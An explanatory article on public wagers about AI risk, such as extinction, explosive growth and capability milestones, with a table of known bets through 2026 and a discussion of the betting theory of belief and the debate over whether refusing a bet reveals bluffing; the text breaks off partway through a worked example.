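# Why few bets on AI risk are made, accepted or honored

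## What a bet on AI risk is, and how many there are

A bet on AI risk is a wager between people who disagree about what artificial intelligence will do. Some researchers and writers expect AI to match people across most intellectual work within a few years. They call this threshold artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though almost every bet defines it differently. Some of them think AGI will multiply economic growth, and some think it may well kill everyone. Others see AI as one more useful technology that will take decades to have its full effect. Since at least 2008, people in these camps have challenged each other to bet on the question, mostly on blogs and social media. Few of the known challenges have led to a bet with a result.

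In August 2026, five people bet on whether US output per person would jump by at least 15% within a year at some point before the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which the economist Benjamin Moll hosts on his website, gives the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 on the jump happening, and Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against it. These sums are the *stakes*, the amounts each side loses if it is wrong. The *odds* are the ratio between the stakes, here 4:1, because Moll and Ho put up $4 for every $1 from the other side.

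The odds of a bet imply a probability. If someone stakes $1 to win $4 on fast growth, and gives it a chance *p*, their expected gain in dollars is 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1. That is zero when *p* is 20%, which is the *implied probability* of the bet. A person who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain $1 for every $1 staked, and a person who believes it is 10% expects to lose 50 cents. Someone who bets against fast growth and puts the chance at 5% expects to gain 75 cents for every $4 staked. Both sides can therefore expect to gain, provided the one betting on fast growth puts the chance above 20% and the other puts it below. Taking the bet reveals little else about what a person believes. MacAskill could think explosive growth unlikely, at 30% say, and still expect to gain from the bet.

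The *resolution criteria* are the written conditions that decide who wins. In this bet, the fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, official figures put real US GDP per person at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because growth is measured from that earlier peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The bettors will count only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. An *arbiter*, a third party both sides accept, decides unclear cases, but the five bettors have put off choosing one. They also aren't using *escrow*, which is money deposited with a third party in advance, and are relying on each other's honor instead.

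### Extinction, the economy and capabilities

The most direct kind of bet is on human extinction, but a pessimist who wins it cannot collect. The usual remedy is a prepaid doom bet, in which the optimist pays first and the pessimist repays more if humanity is still alive at a set date. The economist Bryan Caplan made one with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, and published the terms in a blog post (Caplan, 2017). Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has since taken the pessimist's side twice, once against an animal-welfare donor (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*) and once against Caplan (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

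Other bettors use the economy as a substitute. In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander that the US economy would stay basically normal for three years (Precariat Musings, *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, 2026). DeBoer chose economic terms because they are "more-or-less objective and measurable" (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*), whereas people can argue endlessly over what counts as AGI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has bet that world output will either quadruple or halve by 2044 (Caplan, *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*). Narrower bets cover US unemployment (EA Forum, *Betting*) and a crash in the AI market (Remmelt and Marcus, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*; this Marcus is not the AI critic Gary Marcus, who appears below).

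Capability bets are only about whether an AI system can do a named thing by a given date. The tests have included university exams (Caplan, 2023, *AI Bet!*) and a set of benchmarks and milestones (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*). Another test was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*), a level that AI models reached in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Gary Marcus has used AGI itself as the test three times. Two were challenges to Elon Musk, one made with Wadhwa in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong about* (2022) and the other in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*. The third was an agreed bet with Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*.

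Economic and capability bets have two practical advantages over bets on extinction. Either side can win and live to spend the money, and the result can arrive early enough to change somebody's mind. But they are only loose substitutes. If AI can kill everyone only after it reaches AGI, the chance of extinction by a given date is the chance of AGI by then multiplied by the chance that AGI leads to extinction. Colbourn, for example, told Grilo that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to extinction. (Grilo's own guess for extinction was one in ten million per year.) Two people could agree that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 but put the chance that it leads to extinction at 90% and 1%. Their estimates of extinction would then be 45% and 0.5%, yet they would have no disagreement about AGI's arrival to bet on.

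Conversely, Marcus and Brundage disagree sharply on how soon AI will pass their tests, but both worry about very rapid progress, and Brundage thinks it may need to be slowed. Matthew Barnett, while betting that AI would not soon pass a list of milestones, wrote that there was "a huge gap" between good benchmark scores and a reshaped economy. A reader made the opposite objection to his list, which included a robot that washes dishes, arguing that an AGI might rule every country on earth and still be unable to do that task.

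Economic measures are closer to what people fear, but events unrelated to AI can also change them. Karnofsky would win his bet if a nuclear war halved world output. DeBoer wrote that he had struggled to find thresholds that an ordinary catastrophe would not trigger, since US unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons other than AI.

### The known bets

The table lists the best-known public bets and challenges up to December 2026. In both the names and the stakes, the side that expects AI to have more effect, good or bad, comes first.

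| Date | Sides | Subject | Stakes | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky v. "Unknown" | World survives careless superintelligence | $1,000 v. $10 prepaid | None | Open |
| Jan 2017 | Yudkowsky v. Caplan | Extinction | $200 v. $100 prepaid | Jan 2030 | Open |
| Early 2022 | Yudkowsky v. Christiano | Olympiad gold | No money | 2025 | Settled: gold reached |
| Apr 2022 | Two takers v. Barnett and Besiroglu | Benchmarks and milestones | Up to $1,000 from Barnett and Besiroglu | 2026 or 2030 | Settled: conceded 2023 |
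| Jun 2022 | Musk v. Wadhwa and Marcus, others | AGI | $500,000 offered | 2029 | No reply |
| Jan 2023 | Barnett v. Caplan | University exams | $500 each | Jan 2029 | Open |
| 2024 | Musk v. Marcus, Hankejh | AI smarter than any human | $10 million offered | End of 2025 | No reply |
| Jun 2024 | Colbourn v. Grilo | Extinction | €20,000 v. €10,000 prepaid | End of 2027 | Open |
| Dec 2024 | Brundage v. Marcus | Eight of ten hard tasks | $20,000 v. $2,000, to charity | End of 2027 | Open |
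| c. 2025 | Karnofsky v. Caplan | World output ×4 or halved | $1,000 v. $5,000 | End of 2044 | Open |
| 2025 | Marcus (EA Forum) v. Remmelt | AI market crash | $25,000 v. $5,000 | End of 2026 | Open |
| Sep 2025 | Manheim v. Grilo | US unemployment of 8% | $2,000 | 2027 | Open |
| Feb 2026 | Alexander v. deBoer | US economy stays normal | $5,000 offered | Feb 2029 | Declined; Alexander proposed 2036 |
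| 2026 | Colbourn v. Caplan | Extinction | $500 v. $250 prepaid | Jan 2030 | Open |
| Aug 2026 | MacAskill, Albanie, Cohen v. Moll, Ho | 15% growth in a year | $60,000 v. $240,000 | End of 2033 | Open |

Only one of these bets has both involved money and reached a result, and its losers conceded years early. No other bet for money has reached a result, partly because most of the open bets fall due in 2027 or later.

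The sums bet are tiny compared with the scale of the claims. Both sides' amounts in all twelve agreed bets total roughly $400,000. The August 2026 growth bet accounts for three quarters of that, and Andrew Ho alone for half. The total slightly overstates what is at stake, because Marcus and Brundage have each promised to give their money away whoever wins, so the result will decide only who picks the charity. The largest offers were made to Musk, who did not answer them.

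The money bet on AI risk is tiny compared with spending on AI. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 on milestones that included a single training run costing $1 billion, a million times their stake. Remmelt and Marcus agreed that one sign of a crash would be quarterly data-center revenue below $8.5 billion at the chipmaker Nvidia. At $8.5 billion a quarter, Nvidia would still take in $400,000 about every six minutes. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post thought it absurd to signal sincerity about such serious matters with sums so trivial compared with the bettors' incomes.

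### Bets that nobody wrote down

Nobody keeps a full register of bets on AI risk. Members of LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk since the 2000s, started one called the *Bets Registry*. It lists the 2008 wager, a $3,000 bet between Robin Hanson and Joshua Fox on whether the first dominant AIs will be copies of human brains, and bets on other subjects, such as the Higgs boson and a literary prize for Harry Potter fan fiction. But gwern, Yudkowsky and colleagues last updated the list in May 2022, and it omits Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, made on the same forum a month earlier. The EA Forum has only a provisional tag for posts about betting. The most careful record is Caplan's public inventory of his own bets, on subjects from climate change to college attendance. It has more than 20 bets, by the count in Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024).

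Other bets are known only because a bettor happened to mention them. In a comment under Caplan's 2017 post, Yudkowsky said he had lost several thousand dollars the year before by betting that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat the champion Lee Sedol. That is more than the stakes of most AI bets in the table. Private bets between colleagues are presumably even harder to find.

Offers that come to nothing are even harder to count. Colbourn had a standing offer on X for about a year before he and Grilo made their bet, and Grilo learned of it only two months before the bet. When Grilo announced the bet, several readers offered to bet against Colbourn too, for up to $10,000. Because private bets and failed offers are missing from the record, it understates the number of both bets and refusals, and nobody can say what share of challenges people accept. The public record also depends heavily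 on a few enthusiasts, since Caplan, Yudkowsky, Colbourn or Grilo was involved in eight of the twelve agreed bets.

Still, the scarcity is probably real. Caplan wrote in 2026 that in nine years nobody before Colbourn had tried to make the same bet with him, despite Yudkowsky's large following. He added that people who took their own predictions of doom seriously would be borrowing heavily to enjoy the time left, and that he had never met anyone who claimed to be doing so. Barnett, who had tried to write a bet on AI timelines, found that good concrete ones were very hard to devise. The economist Alex Tabarrok likes to call a bet "a tax on bullshit", but in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) he judged that neither side of the growth bet was bluffing. Far more people make confident claims about AI without betting money on them. They may not quite believe what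 they say, or they may be sincere but kept from betting by the ordinary obstacles.

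## The case that people should bet on what they say they believe

People who take a refusal to bet as a sign of bluffing rely on an old idea in the philosophy of probability, that the odds someone will accept on a claim measure how strongly they believe it. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti both worked this out in the 1920s. According to *The subjective theory*, a history of the idea, neither knew of the other's work, and de Finetti had a complete account by April 1928, perhaps slightly later than Ramsey.

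Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AI reaches some milestone by 2030 and nothing otherwise. If a person would just as soon buy the ticket as sell it at 35 cents, their degree of belief that AI will reach the milestone is 35%. Ramsey thought this way of measuring belief was sound but inexact, because an extra dollar matters more to some people than to others and some people like or dislike gambling itself. De Finetti's answer was to picture the person as a bookmaker who has to name a price and then take bets on either side of it, and who therefore risks having to buy at a price that is too high or sell at one that is too low.

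A person who pays inconsistent prices for bets can lose money whatever happens. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives a simple example. Someone pays 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains today, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. They have spent $1.10 and will get back $1.

Few people would make that mistake about rain, but it is easy to miss in a set of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2030, a 40% chance of arriving in the 2030s, and a 50% chance of arriving before 2040. A bookmaker sells the forecaster $1 tickets on the first two claims for 30 and 40 cents, and buys a $1 ticket on the third from the forecaster for 50 cents. If AGI arrives before 2040, the forecaster collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another. If it doesn't, no ticket pays. The forecaster loses 20 cents either way, because the first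 two chances add up to 70% and the forecaster said 50%.

Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and de Finetti called beliefs *coherent* if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that whenever someone's odds break the rules of probability, some combination of bets at those odds guarantees them a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved the converse in 1955, that nobody can make a Dutch book against odds that obey the rules.

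However, two people can both be coherent and disagree almost completely. One can give human extinction by 2030 a 99% chance and survival a 1% chance, and the other can reverse the numbers. The Dutch book theorem also doesn't oblige anyone to bet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone with incoherent beliefs can avoid the sure loss by declining the bets. Ramsey and de Finetti explained why odds can measure belief. The argument that people *ought* to bet on their beliefs came later, mostly from economists.

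### From metal prices to a "tax on bullshit"

People challenged their opponents to bet long before the theory existed. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) quotes a challenge from about 1651 by chemical physicians, whom the established doctors had shut out of teaching. They proposed to take 200 or 500 poor people with fevers and similar illnesses, divide them by lot between the two schools, and count the funerals. Each side would stake 300 florins.

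The best-known modern example is the bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had become famous for predicting mass famine. Ehrlich had written that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. Simon offered to accept that bet or, more realistically, to stake $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. He let Ehrlich choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and in September 1980 the two sides agreed on a notional purchase of $200 of each. If the metals cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. All five prices fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

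Admirers of the bet like that Ehrlich, the pessimist, picked the terms, lost, and paid. Simon also took the riskier side. Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000, even if the metals became worthless, while Simon would have owed $2,000 if prices had tripled, and more if they had risen further. Like many AI bets, it used a substitute for the real dispute, since Ehrlich had warned about hunger and collapse but the bet was on metal prices.

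That same year Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, proposed a betting market on every major scientific dispute, with the current odds treated as the consensus. He complained that academics earn rewards "for telling a good story, rather than for being right", and he wanted them to "put up or shut up" by attaching at least a token bet to their claims.

Hanson's main example is Alfred Wegener. Geologists dismissed his theory of continental drift as impossible in 1915 but accepted it in the 1960s. In Hanson's telling, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds that implied a 20% chance that he would be proved right. His critics would then have had to accept that figure, and with it the importance of his research, or bet enough to push the odds closer to "impossible". They could no longer have defeated him with silence or ridicule. On this account, the norm protects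 people with strange ideas, so it could protect either side of the AI risk debate, since both have been called cranks.

Alex Tabarrok, a colleague of Hanson's, supplied the slogan in his Marginal Revolution post *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (November 2012). He was defending the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had offered to bet a critic. Tabarrok argued that a forecaster who believes his own odds should be willing to take either side of a modest bet at those odds. He suggested that newspapers go further and bet part of each pundit's salary on the pundit's own forecasts, picking the side at random and revealing it only after the event. As with de Finetti's bookmaker, the person who sets the odds would not choose the side. The pundit would then have a reason to be accurate and none to root for a particular result.

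Bryan Caplan, who teaches in the same department, is the harshest of the three. In January 2016, he wrote on Econlib, an economics website, that he had thought betting was for fools until he met Hanson. He now thought that thinkers who won't back their opinions with money are "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". In *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, a later post on his blog Bet On It, he wrote that people who refuse to bet at all know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about.

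Caplan has published a "Bettor's Oath", in which he promises never to shame an opponent who loses, because he considers someone who bets and loses more honorable than the many who "live by loose and idle talk". He wrote on Econlib in July 2013 that he wanted to clearly distinguish people who measure their words from people who exaggerate, speak vaguely and then claim that events have proved them right. He thinks the second group is so much larger that the first is hard to find.

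### What a bet is supposed to do

The least controversial argument is that a bet forces people to say what they mean. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), Tabarrok quotes the economist Adam Ozimek's complaint that bloggers often convey an attitude toward a position without making any particular criticism of it. Nobody can bet on an attitude, and a claim like "AI will transform the economy" commits its author to very little. The growth bet of August 2026, by contrast, specifies a statistic, a threshold of 15%, a rule for recessions and a final date. Much of the benefit comes from agreeing on the wording, which the two sides have to do before any money changes hands.

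The tax in Tabarrok's slogan is the money people expect to lose when they bet on claims they have exaggerated. Suppose a commentator says an event is 90% likely but privately thinks it is 50% likely. Betting at the stated odds means risking $9 to win $1, so the commentator expects to lose $4 (0.5 × $9 − 0.5 × $1). Someone who really believes 90% expects to break even on the same bet. In general, the expected loss is the gap between the stated and believed probabilities multiplied by the total stakes (here 40% of $10), so it grows with the exaggeration.

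But a commentator can avoid the tax by declining to bet, so these economists want a norm under which refusing also damages a person's reputation. In Bet On It's *What's Libertarian About Betting?*, Caplan imagines a world where any public figure who won't bet large sums on their literal statements becomes a laughingstock. "Hysterical doom-saying and promises of utopia vanish from public discourse", he writes, because nobody serious can afford them. His examples are a proposed invasion of Libya and the minimum wage, but the passage would apply equally well to people who predict doom or utopia from AI.

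In *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers why hardly any social group has a norm of betting on stated beliefs. He suggests that an offer to bet can make a person look quarrelsome, greedy, impulsive or too earnest for polite conversation, and can seem to favor whoever is richer. If he is right, someone who offers bets when few others do looks worse each time, and would look less bad if everyone did it. Hanson adds that he would probably have asked this question sooner if he had not spent years advocating bets.

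Another argument is that a bet leaves a record. The World Economic Forum's *This is how to settle public debates* (2016) describes how pundits usually go on arguing about what happened and who had predicted it. It contrasts this with a bet that Caplan made in early 2014 with the economist Tyler Cowen, who wagered that US unemployment would not fall below 5% in the next 20 years. Two years later it was 4.9%, so Caplan had clearly won. Caplan thinks a single win counts only a little in the winner's favor, but a long run of wins is strong evidence of good judgment. LessWrong's page on betting suggests that a bet may also help the loser judge their own confidence better, because losing even a small sum makes an error more vivid than merely being wrong does.

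People who try to bet sometimes find that they already agree on the odds. Suppose one person warns that AI could wreck the job market and another calls the warnings overblown, but both put the chance of 10% unemployment by 2030 at 15%. No bet can appeal to both of them, since any odds that are good for one are bad for the other. They differ in tone, or about how much a 15% risk should worry people. A reader of Caplan's 2016 post made the related point that because both sides have to agree to the same terms, neither can go on attacking a position that the other doesn't hold. Something like this may have happened when Scott Alexander answered Freddie deBoer's three-year offer by proposing 2036, since part of their disagreement was apparently about dates.

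Bets are also meant to inform the audience. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, one defender of the practice compared bets with ordinary arguments, which also take time and effort and rarely benefit the people who make them directly. The defender argued that people generally risk more on beliefs they hold more strongly, so listeners can reasonably adjust their own opinions in response to a bet.

The case for betting on stated beliefs holds only if a bet reveals what the bettor thinks, and Tabarrok concedes that some bets don't. The economist Noah Smith once made bets with two people who each thought him an idiot for doing so, but he had arranged the bets so that he could not lose. Tabarrok replies that most private bets are too unusual to offset with another bet. This seems right for AI, since someone who has bet against a dishwashing robot would struggle to find a market for betting on one.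 Tabarrok also asserts that even small bets change what people say. That would matter a great deal because most AI bets are small, but his post cites no study to support the claim.

Cowen, another George Mason economist, has long argued against this, partly on the grounds that people already reveal their beliefs through their investments. Caplan replies in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that nobody can work out a stranger's beliefs from their portfolio. Most people choose their investments by simple rules and then leave them alone. Someone who holds an index fund is betting on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and much else at once. A correct forecast that unemployment will fall may also earn nothing in the stock market, because share prices already reflect it if other investors expect the same. A bet with someone who disagrees will still pay. Caplan calls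 bets "the gold standard of belief revelation" because each one concerns a single question.

### Accept the bet or change your mind

The version of the norm most familiar to people who worry about AI comes from LessWrong. Its page on betting states, roughly, that a person offered a bet should either accept it, because they expect to make money, or update their beliefs until the bet no longer looks profitable.

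At 4:1 odds, for example, a person who gives fast growth a 40% chance but turns the bet down has to lower their estimate to 20% or less.

This is milder than Caplan's position, because changing one's mind is a respectable way out. It can even be a sensible response to the offer. People tend to propose bets when they think they know something, so a precise offer from a confident stranger is a reason to wonder what one has missed. Economists call this danger *adverse selection*. Someone might honestly lower their estimate from 40% to 18% on hearing the offer and then refuse it. Caplan allows for something similar in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, which concludes that the norm taxes people who think out loud and then won't back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

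The LessWrong page mentions some theoretical exceptions, which come from thought experiments, and a practical one, which is doubt about whether the other side will pay. That doubt can matter even when the odds look generous. The same person, with a 40% belief, might be offered a bet that stakes $1 to win $4. They have a 60% chance of losing the dollar, so their expected winnings must exceed 60 cents for the bet to be worth taking. If they put the chance of being paid after a win at *r*, their expected winnings are 0.4 × *r* × $4, which exceeds 60 cents only if *r* is above 37.5%. Someone who trusts the other side less than that can refuse the bet and still believe 40%.

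### Long odds on doom

The norm applies to people who expect AI to bring doom or upheaval within a few years. Most of the public and most investors don't share their view, so they should be able to find bets that look very good to them. A skeptic who thinks upheaval by 2030 has a 2% chance can offer 20:1 odds and still expect to gain 58 cents for every dollar the other side stakes. A believer who gives it a 50% chance expects to gain $9.50 per dollar staked on the same bet. The further apart two people's estimates are, the better a bet can look to both of them, and estimates in the AI debate are very far apart. On this view, it is strange that so few of these people bet.

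Long odds are also the standard reply to people who say they are too cautious to bet. When a reader of Caplan's 2016 post objected that a confident person might simply dislike risk, another answered that there must be *some* odds at which even a very cautious person would bet. Several critics said Caplan's bets were too small to prove anything, and his defenders asked why, in that case, so few people would take them. One defender noted that people can reject a large bet as too risky and a small one as meaningless, but that they are always free to make a counteroffer. Caplan had already said, in an exchange reprinted by Econlib (2013), that getting wrong people to bet is "like pulling teeth".

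A person who expects extinction has a better excuse for not betting, since they can't collect if they are right. Skeptics reply that a prepaid bet removes this excuse, because the pessimist receives the money up front. Greg Colbourn, for example, must repay Vasco Grilo double if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, a pessimist on these terms breaks even at a 50% chance of extinction, and at 80% expects to repay only 40 cents for each euro received. Caplan makes the same argument about borrowing from a bank when he remarks that true believers in doom would be borrowing heavily.

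The challenge is strongest when believers want something from everyone else. Another of Caplan's readers argued in 2016 that people who aren't sure enough of a claim to risk a little of their own wealth on it aren't sure enough to impose its costs on others. The reader was thinking of government policy in general, but the argument also applies to some people who fear AI, because they want governments to halt its development at great expense to those who don't share the fear. It applies equally to executives who assure the public that their systems are safe, because the public bears the risk if they are wrong. Gary Marcus applied it to people who promise remarkable advances by a given date when he challenged Elon Musk.

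## The case that a refused bet shows little

Tyler Cowen thinks a person can turn down every bet and still mean what they say. He argued this on Marginal Revolution in March 2009, after a reader asked about Paul Krugman's refusal to bet some of his Nobel Prize money against another economist, Greg Mankiw. Krugman had attacked Mankiw for doubting the Obama administration's growth forecast, and Mankiw had offered to bet on it.

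Cowen feared that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". He writes about hundreds of topics, often stating or implying a prediction, and hundreds of readers might want to bet with him. He asked why he couldn't refuse them all. A writer who felt obliged to accept would have to spend time wording bets, keeping records and collecting money, and the easiest way to save that time would be to publish fewer ideas.

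Caplan replied on Bet On It that the norm penalizes people who think out loud and then ignore good criticism. On that account, the norm would spare a blogger who suggests that AI will abolish office work by 2030 and drops the idea when readers object. But someone has to decide which objections were good, and the blogger and the critics will rarely agree.

In a follow-up on Marginal Revolution (2009), Cowen argued that never betting is an acceptable default, since nobody bets on more than a small share of their views. He said people can show commitment to the truth in other ways, such as by earning a reputation for seeking it. He also thought money could be the wrong signal, as when someone gives their wife cash for Valentine's Day.

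He also appeals to track records, noting that very few of the scientists who influenced him most made public bets. He returned to this point on Marginal Revolution (2013), writing that science, journalism and corporate innovation had succeeded mostly without small personal bets, and sometimes while banning them. He saw no comparable record of success for betting, and suspected that its advocates just enjoyed seeing people get their comeuppance.

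Caplan denied that motive. Hanson answered in *Suspecting Truth-Hiders*, on Overcoming Bias, that successful institutions may tolerate a lot of hypocrisy and do well for other reasons. A restaurant inspector who finds the staff hiding something assumes they do so for their own benefit, and Hanson thinks habits that shield people from incentives to be accurate deserve the same suspicion.

Cowen's examples show that people can do excellent work without betting, so a refusal is poor evidence that someone is a bad thinker. They don't show that betting would have made the work worse. Scientists and companies face other tests, such as experiments and sales, while a claim about what AI will do in 2035 faces few before then.

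### Bold claims

Eli Dourado, another participant in the 2013 argument, worried in *Some points on betting* that a betting norm would push people to repeat conventional views to avoid being challenged. According to the LessWrong essay *rationalism and social rationalism*, the challenges do tend to go to people with unusual opinions. Dourado also suggested that wrong claims can be useful. A large supply of bold, poorly supported claims delays agreement by giving everyone more to consider, but some turn out to be true, and people may find the truth sooner because somebody made them.

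Hanson argued the reverse, that betting would have protected Alfred Wegener and his theory of drifting continents. Which view is right depends largely on the odds. A critic in a discussion on Overcoming Bias pointed out that personal bets are usually at even money, which are terrible odds for an idea that is probably wrong but would be valuable if right. A researcher who gives an unpopular theory a 15% chance expects to lose 70 cents per dollar bet at even money, but to gain 50 cents at 9:1.

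A flexible norm would therefore penalize people for overstating an unlikely idea but not for proposing it. The critic doubted, though, that two people would often agree on fair odds for such an idea. Dourado's worry also still applies to ideas without odds, because someone who first describes a way AI could go wrong may have no idea how likely it is.

Another reader in that discussion asked what a bet adds to an argument. Suppose one engineer draws a circuit and bets that it works, while another draws one and supplies a competent analysis. The analysis is much more useful, because the bet shows only that the engineer is confident. A defender of betting replied that a famous investor who buys into a company without giving reasons might well persuade other people to buy. But the investor has a long record of good picks, and few people who forecast AI do. When a stranger refuses to bet on AI,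 the audience therefore loses only a sign of how strongly the stranger believes the claim.

### Not worth the trouble

Scott Sumner, an economist who blogs about monetary policy, explained on Econlib in December 2024 why he doesn't bet. He cares more about his time than about small sums of money, and he hates hassle. If he loses a bet he feels bad, and if he wins $50 from a friend he feels bad for the friend. A stranger might not pay up after losing, but Sumner knows that he himself would, so the bet favors the stranger.

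Before the 2024 US election, Sumner wrote on his blog that Donald Trump had a 75% chance of winning and a 50% chance of winning the popular vote. He recalls that betting markets gave about 60% to 65% for the election and 25% to 30% for the popular vote. Given Sumner's 50% estimate, a $100 bet on the popular vote, at 30 cents for a contract that pays $1, had an expected profit of about $67. He didn't place the bet, because he didn't want to set up an account and learn how the markets worked. He had published exact probabilities that disagreed with the market, so his decision not to bet doesn't suggest that his forecast was vague.

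Even at slightly favorable odds, a large bet would be a bad one for him and his wife. He thinks of the money as "our money", and she would not enjoy seeing him lose thousands of dollars on politics.

Winning could also be unpleasant. Sumner remembers a post in which Elon Musk, as Sumner read it, predicted that the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried would escape arrest because he had donated to Democrats. Sumner was sure this was wrong, but he thinks that if he had bet Musk and won, hostile readers would have challenged him to many more bets, some too vague to settle. They would have taunted him for refusing any of them, and he would have worried about collecting on those he accepted.

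One commenter asked why someone so bothered by trolls would blog at all. The commenter argued that trolls can post nonsense for free, and that asking them to stake money would make posting it cost something. The commenter found it easier to understand the difficulty of collecting from people who can delay payment.

Another, Don Geddis, agreed with everything Sumner had written but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He recommended small bets among friends to sharpen one's own thinking, since friends have to agree on exact terms and then face the result. They can trust each other to pay, and the real stakes are bragging rights. This answers most of Sumner's practical complaints. But Geddis said such bets needn't be public, so his argument gives outsiders no reason to draw conclusions from a refusal.

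Sumner also dislikes judging economists by their forecasts. He doubts he can predict big swings in total spending, but believes he knows how to prevent them. Similarly, a person can think an AI safety rule would make a disaster less likely without having any view on when the disaster might come, and a bet about dates would not test that belief.

He accepts that his practical reasons for refusing get weaker as the odds improve, and he can imagine an offer so good that his wife would insist he take it. A skeptic's long odds should look that good to someone who expects AI upheaval within a few years.

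### Belief without betting

Philosophers object more generally that a person's willingness to bet may not match the strength of their beliefs. Someone who hates gambling may refuse bets at any price and still be surer of some things than of others. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson, 2014) gives several examples in which a bet disturbs the belief it is supposed to measure. In one, which the paper credits to the philosopher Alan Hájek, a person is fairly confident of falling asleep tonight but might lie awake trying to win if they bet on it. They can sensibly refuse the bet and still be just as confident that they would fall asleep without it.

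In another example, a bettor knows that all the money in a bet on a coin toss will turn out to be counterfeit if the coin lands heads. They still give heads a 50% chance, but they won't bet on it at even money, because any winnings would be fake, while they would lose real money if the coin landed tails. A pessimist who bets on extinction has a similar problem, because they would be dead if they won and couldn't use the money.

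People can also influence what they bet on. The head of an AI company who bets that it will release a new system by June can hurry the release if the prize is large enough. Whether they take the bet depends on the size of the prize as well as how likely a release by June seemed beforehand.

Frank Ramsey, who helped found the betting theory of belief, saw part of this problem in 1926. He compared offering a bet to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge that changes the field. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later suggested that bets are like thermometers, which are reliable only within a certain range. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that bets have no such safe range, because an offer to bet can be evidence about any subject. On their account, a bettor is concerned with how likely the claim would be if they made the bet, given that they have the chance to make it. That can differ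 a lot from how likely they thought the claim was before anyone mentioned betting.

### Why an offer is evidence

Suppose a skeptic gives an AI milestone a 20% chance of being reached this year. At even money, the skeptic would expect to gain 60 cents per dollar by betting against it. Then an employee of a leading AI company offers that bet. The skeptic thinks the employee would be 60% likely to make the offer if the milestone were coming, because the employee would have seen early results, and only 10% likely otherwise. After the offer, the skeptic should put the chance of the milestone at 60% (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, out of a total of 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20). The skeptic would now expect to lose 20 cents per dollar on the same bet.

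Because of adverse selection, a skeptic can sincerely state a belief in public and still refuse the first bet offered, so the refusal doesn't prove that the skeptic was bluffing.

The same problem affects Tabarrok's argument that a forecaster who believes their own odds should take either side of a bet. Rabinowicz and Eriksson imagine a bookmaker who tells someone which side of a bet they must take only after they have agreed to it. If the bookmaker has already seen how a coin landed, the other person can reasonably believe that the chance of heads is 50% and still lose money by offering to bet at those odds, because the bookmaker can assign them the losing side. Tabarrok's scheme for newspapers avoids this because the newspaper would pick the side at random.

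People can also read too much into an offer. In a comment on Rischel's *Bets and updating* (2019), the writer gwern noted that bookmakers worry constantly about informed bettors, but added that someone who adopts a stranger's odds after being offered a five-cent bet is very easy to fool. An offer is stronger evidence if a mistake would be expensive for the person making it and that person is likely to know something.

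The economists Milgrom and Stokey took this reasoning much further in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). They proved that, under certain assumptions, rational people will never bet with each other just because they have different information. In their example, two people, here called Ann and Ben, are considering a $1 bet at even money. Ann wins if some claim is true, and Ben wins if it is false. There are five possible situations. Both know how likely each one is and how likely the claim is to be true in it, but neither can always tell which situation they are in.

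| Situation | How likely it is | Chance that the claim is true | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | It is 5 | It is 4 or 5 |

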